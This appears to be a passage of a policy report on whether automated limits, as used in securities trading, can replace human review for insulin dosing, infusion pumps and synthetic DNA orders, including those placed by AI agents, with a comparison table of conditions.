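Control-IQ, a widely used insulin-dosing system, predicts the user's glucose 30 minutes ahead. If it predicts a level below 70 milligrams per decilitre, it suspends the regular flow of insulin. If it predicts a level above 180, it can give an extra dose, but no more than once an hour and only 60 percent of the amount it calculates. This caution is sensible because too much insulin can cause unconsciousness within hours, while slightly high glucose usually does its damage over years.

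Automated insulin delivery is the clearest example in these three fields of software that acts without a person reviewing each output. But the conditions are unusually favourable, because the program controls only one drug and the sensor soon shows whether the last dose was too large, so later doses can correct for it. The limits don't replace people entirely, since users still enter their meals and doctors choose settings such as the normal rate of insulin.

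### When stopping is dangerous

A kill switch is more dangerous on an infusion pump than on a trading firm's router. The firm loses some business when the router is switched off, but a patient who depends on a drug to maintain blood pressure can die within minutes if the pump stops. Infusion pumps therefore have backup batteries that keep the drug flowing in a power cut, according to *Implementation of Smart Infusion Pumps*.

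A hard limit on a pump should reject any new setting that exceeds it and leave the current infusion running. If a nurse tries to raise a rate from 8 to 80, the patient should continue to receive 8 while somebody finds the mistake. This works for a faulty change but not for an infusion that has been wrong from the start, so staff still need a way to stop the pump. If an opioid is slowing a patient's breathing, stopping the infusion is the safest choice.

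Too much or too little insulin is dangerous. A person with type 1 diabetes who gets none can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. If Control-IQ loses the sensor signal for 20 minutes, it stops adjusting doses and returns to the preset rate instead of shutting off the insulin.

Dose limits therefore protect well against gross errors, but they are a poor substitute for the person who decides what a patient needs. An AI agent could reasonably adjust a drug without a person reviewing each dose if a sensor measured the effect quickly and the pump could return to a safe rate. Few drugs meet both conditions as well as insulin does.

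### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories order synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, from the US technical standards agency NIST, describes the technology as dual-use, meaning it supports valuable research but could also help someone cause harm.

DNA suppliers can screen both the order and the buyer. Sequence screening checks the order for "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Customer screening checks who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. Both are necessary because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a sequence that a supplier should not sell to a stranger. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, also recommends verifying later recipients of such material and keeping records of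 each transfer.

Trading limits are of little use for DNA orders because harm has no simple unit. Two orders might be the same length and cost $200 each, though one encodes a harmless protein and the other part of a toxin. A size limit or credit threshold would treat them identically. Adding up a customer's orders doesn't help much either, since a thousand harmless orders are still harmless. Suppliers also screen separately and don't share totals of what each customer has ordered.

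The trading control closest to DNA order screening is the restricted securities list, which blocks an order because of what it contains. But a restricted stock is easy to identify, whereas it takes expert judgement to assess the danger of a DNA sequence, which depends on its biological function and who will use it. A payments company can also limit its losses from errors and set aside money to cover them, such as $500 for ten mistakes of $50. A DNA supplier can't do this because an error could lead to an epidemic, and no supplier could compensate the victims.

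DNA orders usually allow time for human review. They take days to make and ship, so an expert can examine a flagged order without much inconvenience to the customer. The supplier's staff, not the buyer, decide whether to fill it. This avoids the weakness of Citigroup's warnings, which the trader placing the order could override.

### The rules on DNA screening

On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced its 2024 framework with a stricter DNA screening policy that will take full effect in October 2027. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, summarises the requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening tools that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged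 orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. They must block any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. This check resembles a pre-trade control at the router's exit, since it is the last point where a program can stop the order.

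The policy is tougher than the market access rule in one way, because NIST will test screening tools and suppliers by trying to find their weaknesses, whereas a broker-dealer's chief executive certifies the firm's own controls. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

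The policy is also much narrower because it doesn't bind buyers without federal funding. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. It also notes that a future administration could revise the policy, and that NIST's work depends on its budget. Rule 15c3-5 worked partly because it applied to every broker-dealer with market access, so no broker could win customers by skipping the checks. DNA suppliers need the same protection from cheaper competitors, and major US suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market.

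The UK, the EU and New Zealand are pursuing similar measures. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US requirements could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers. Financial markets offer some support for this, since a foreign fund must go through a broker-dealer's checks to trade on a US exchange.

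*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of companies that supply DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, 90 percent of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests, and legitimate buyers to keep cheap and easy access. These targets are useful measures of progress, but a high pass rate doesn't limit the harm from a single missed order the way a credit threshold limits a loss.

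Numerical limits can't replace human review of DNA orders. Automatic screening can clear most orders and send the rest to experts. If an AI agent places the order, the supplier should verify the organisation behind it and obtain the name of a person accountable for how the DNA is used.

### The three fields compared with trading

The table applies the seven conditions for transferring a limit. A yes is encouraging in every row except the one on adaptation.

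| Condition | Trading | Payments by AI agents | Drug infusion | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed format | Yes | Yes for the payment, less so for the goods | Yes | Partly: the format is simple but the meaning is not |
| Measurable harm | Mostly, in money | Mostly, in money | Partly: the safe dose depends on the patient | No |
| One gate, run by whoever is liable | Yes, the broker-dealer | Not yet: several companies check, and liability is unsettled | Partly: staff can bypass the library | Partly: there are many suppliers and benchtop machines |
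| Independent reference value | Yes, the market quote | Yes, the user's signed limits | Partly: a stand-alone pump lacks the prescription | Partly: a list of sequences of concern |
| Safe to refuse or delay | Usually | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Affordable or reversible errors | Usually, if limits are tight | Usually, if caps are low | Not always | No |
| Producer adapts to the check | Yes | Yes, an agent can split payments | Sometimes: nurses work around limits | Yes, if the buyer is malicious |
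| **Can limits replace human review?** | **For errors and exposure, not for purpose** | **For small, routine purchases** | **For insulin, within set bounds; rarely for other drugs** | **No** |
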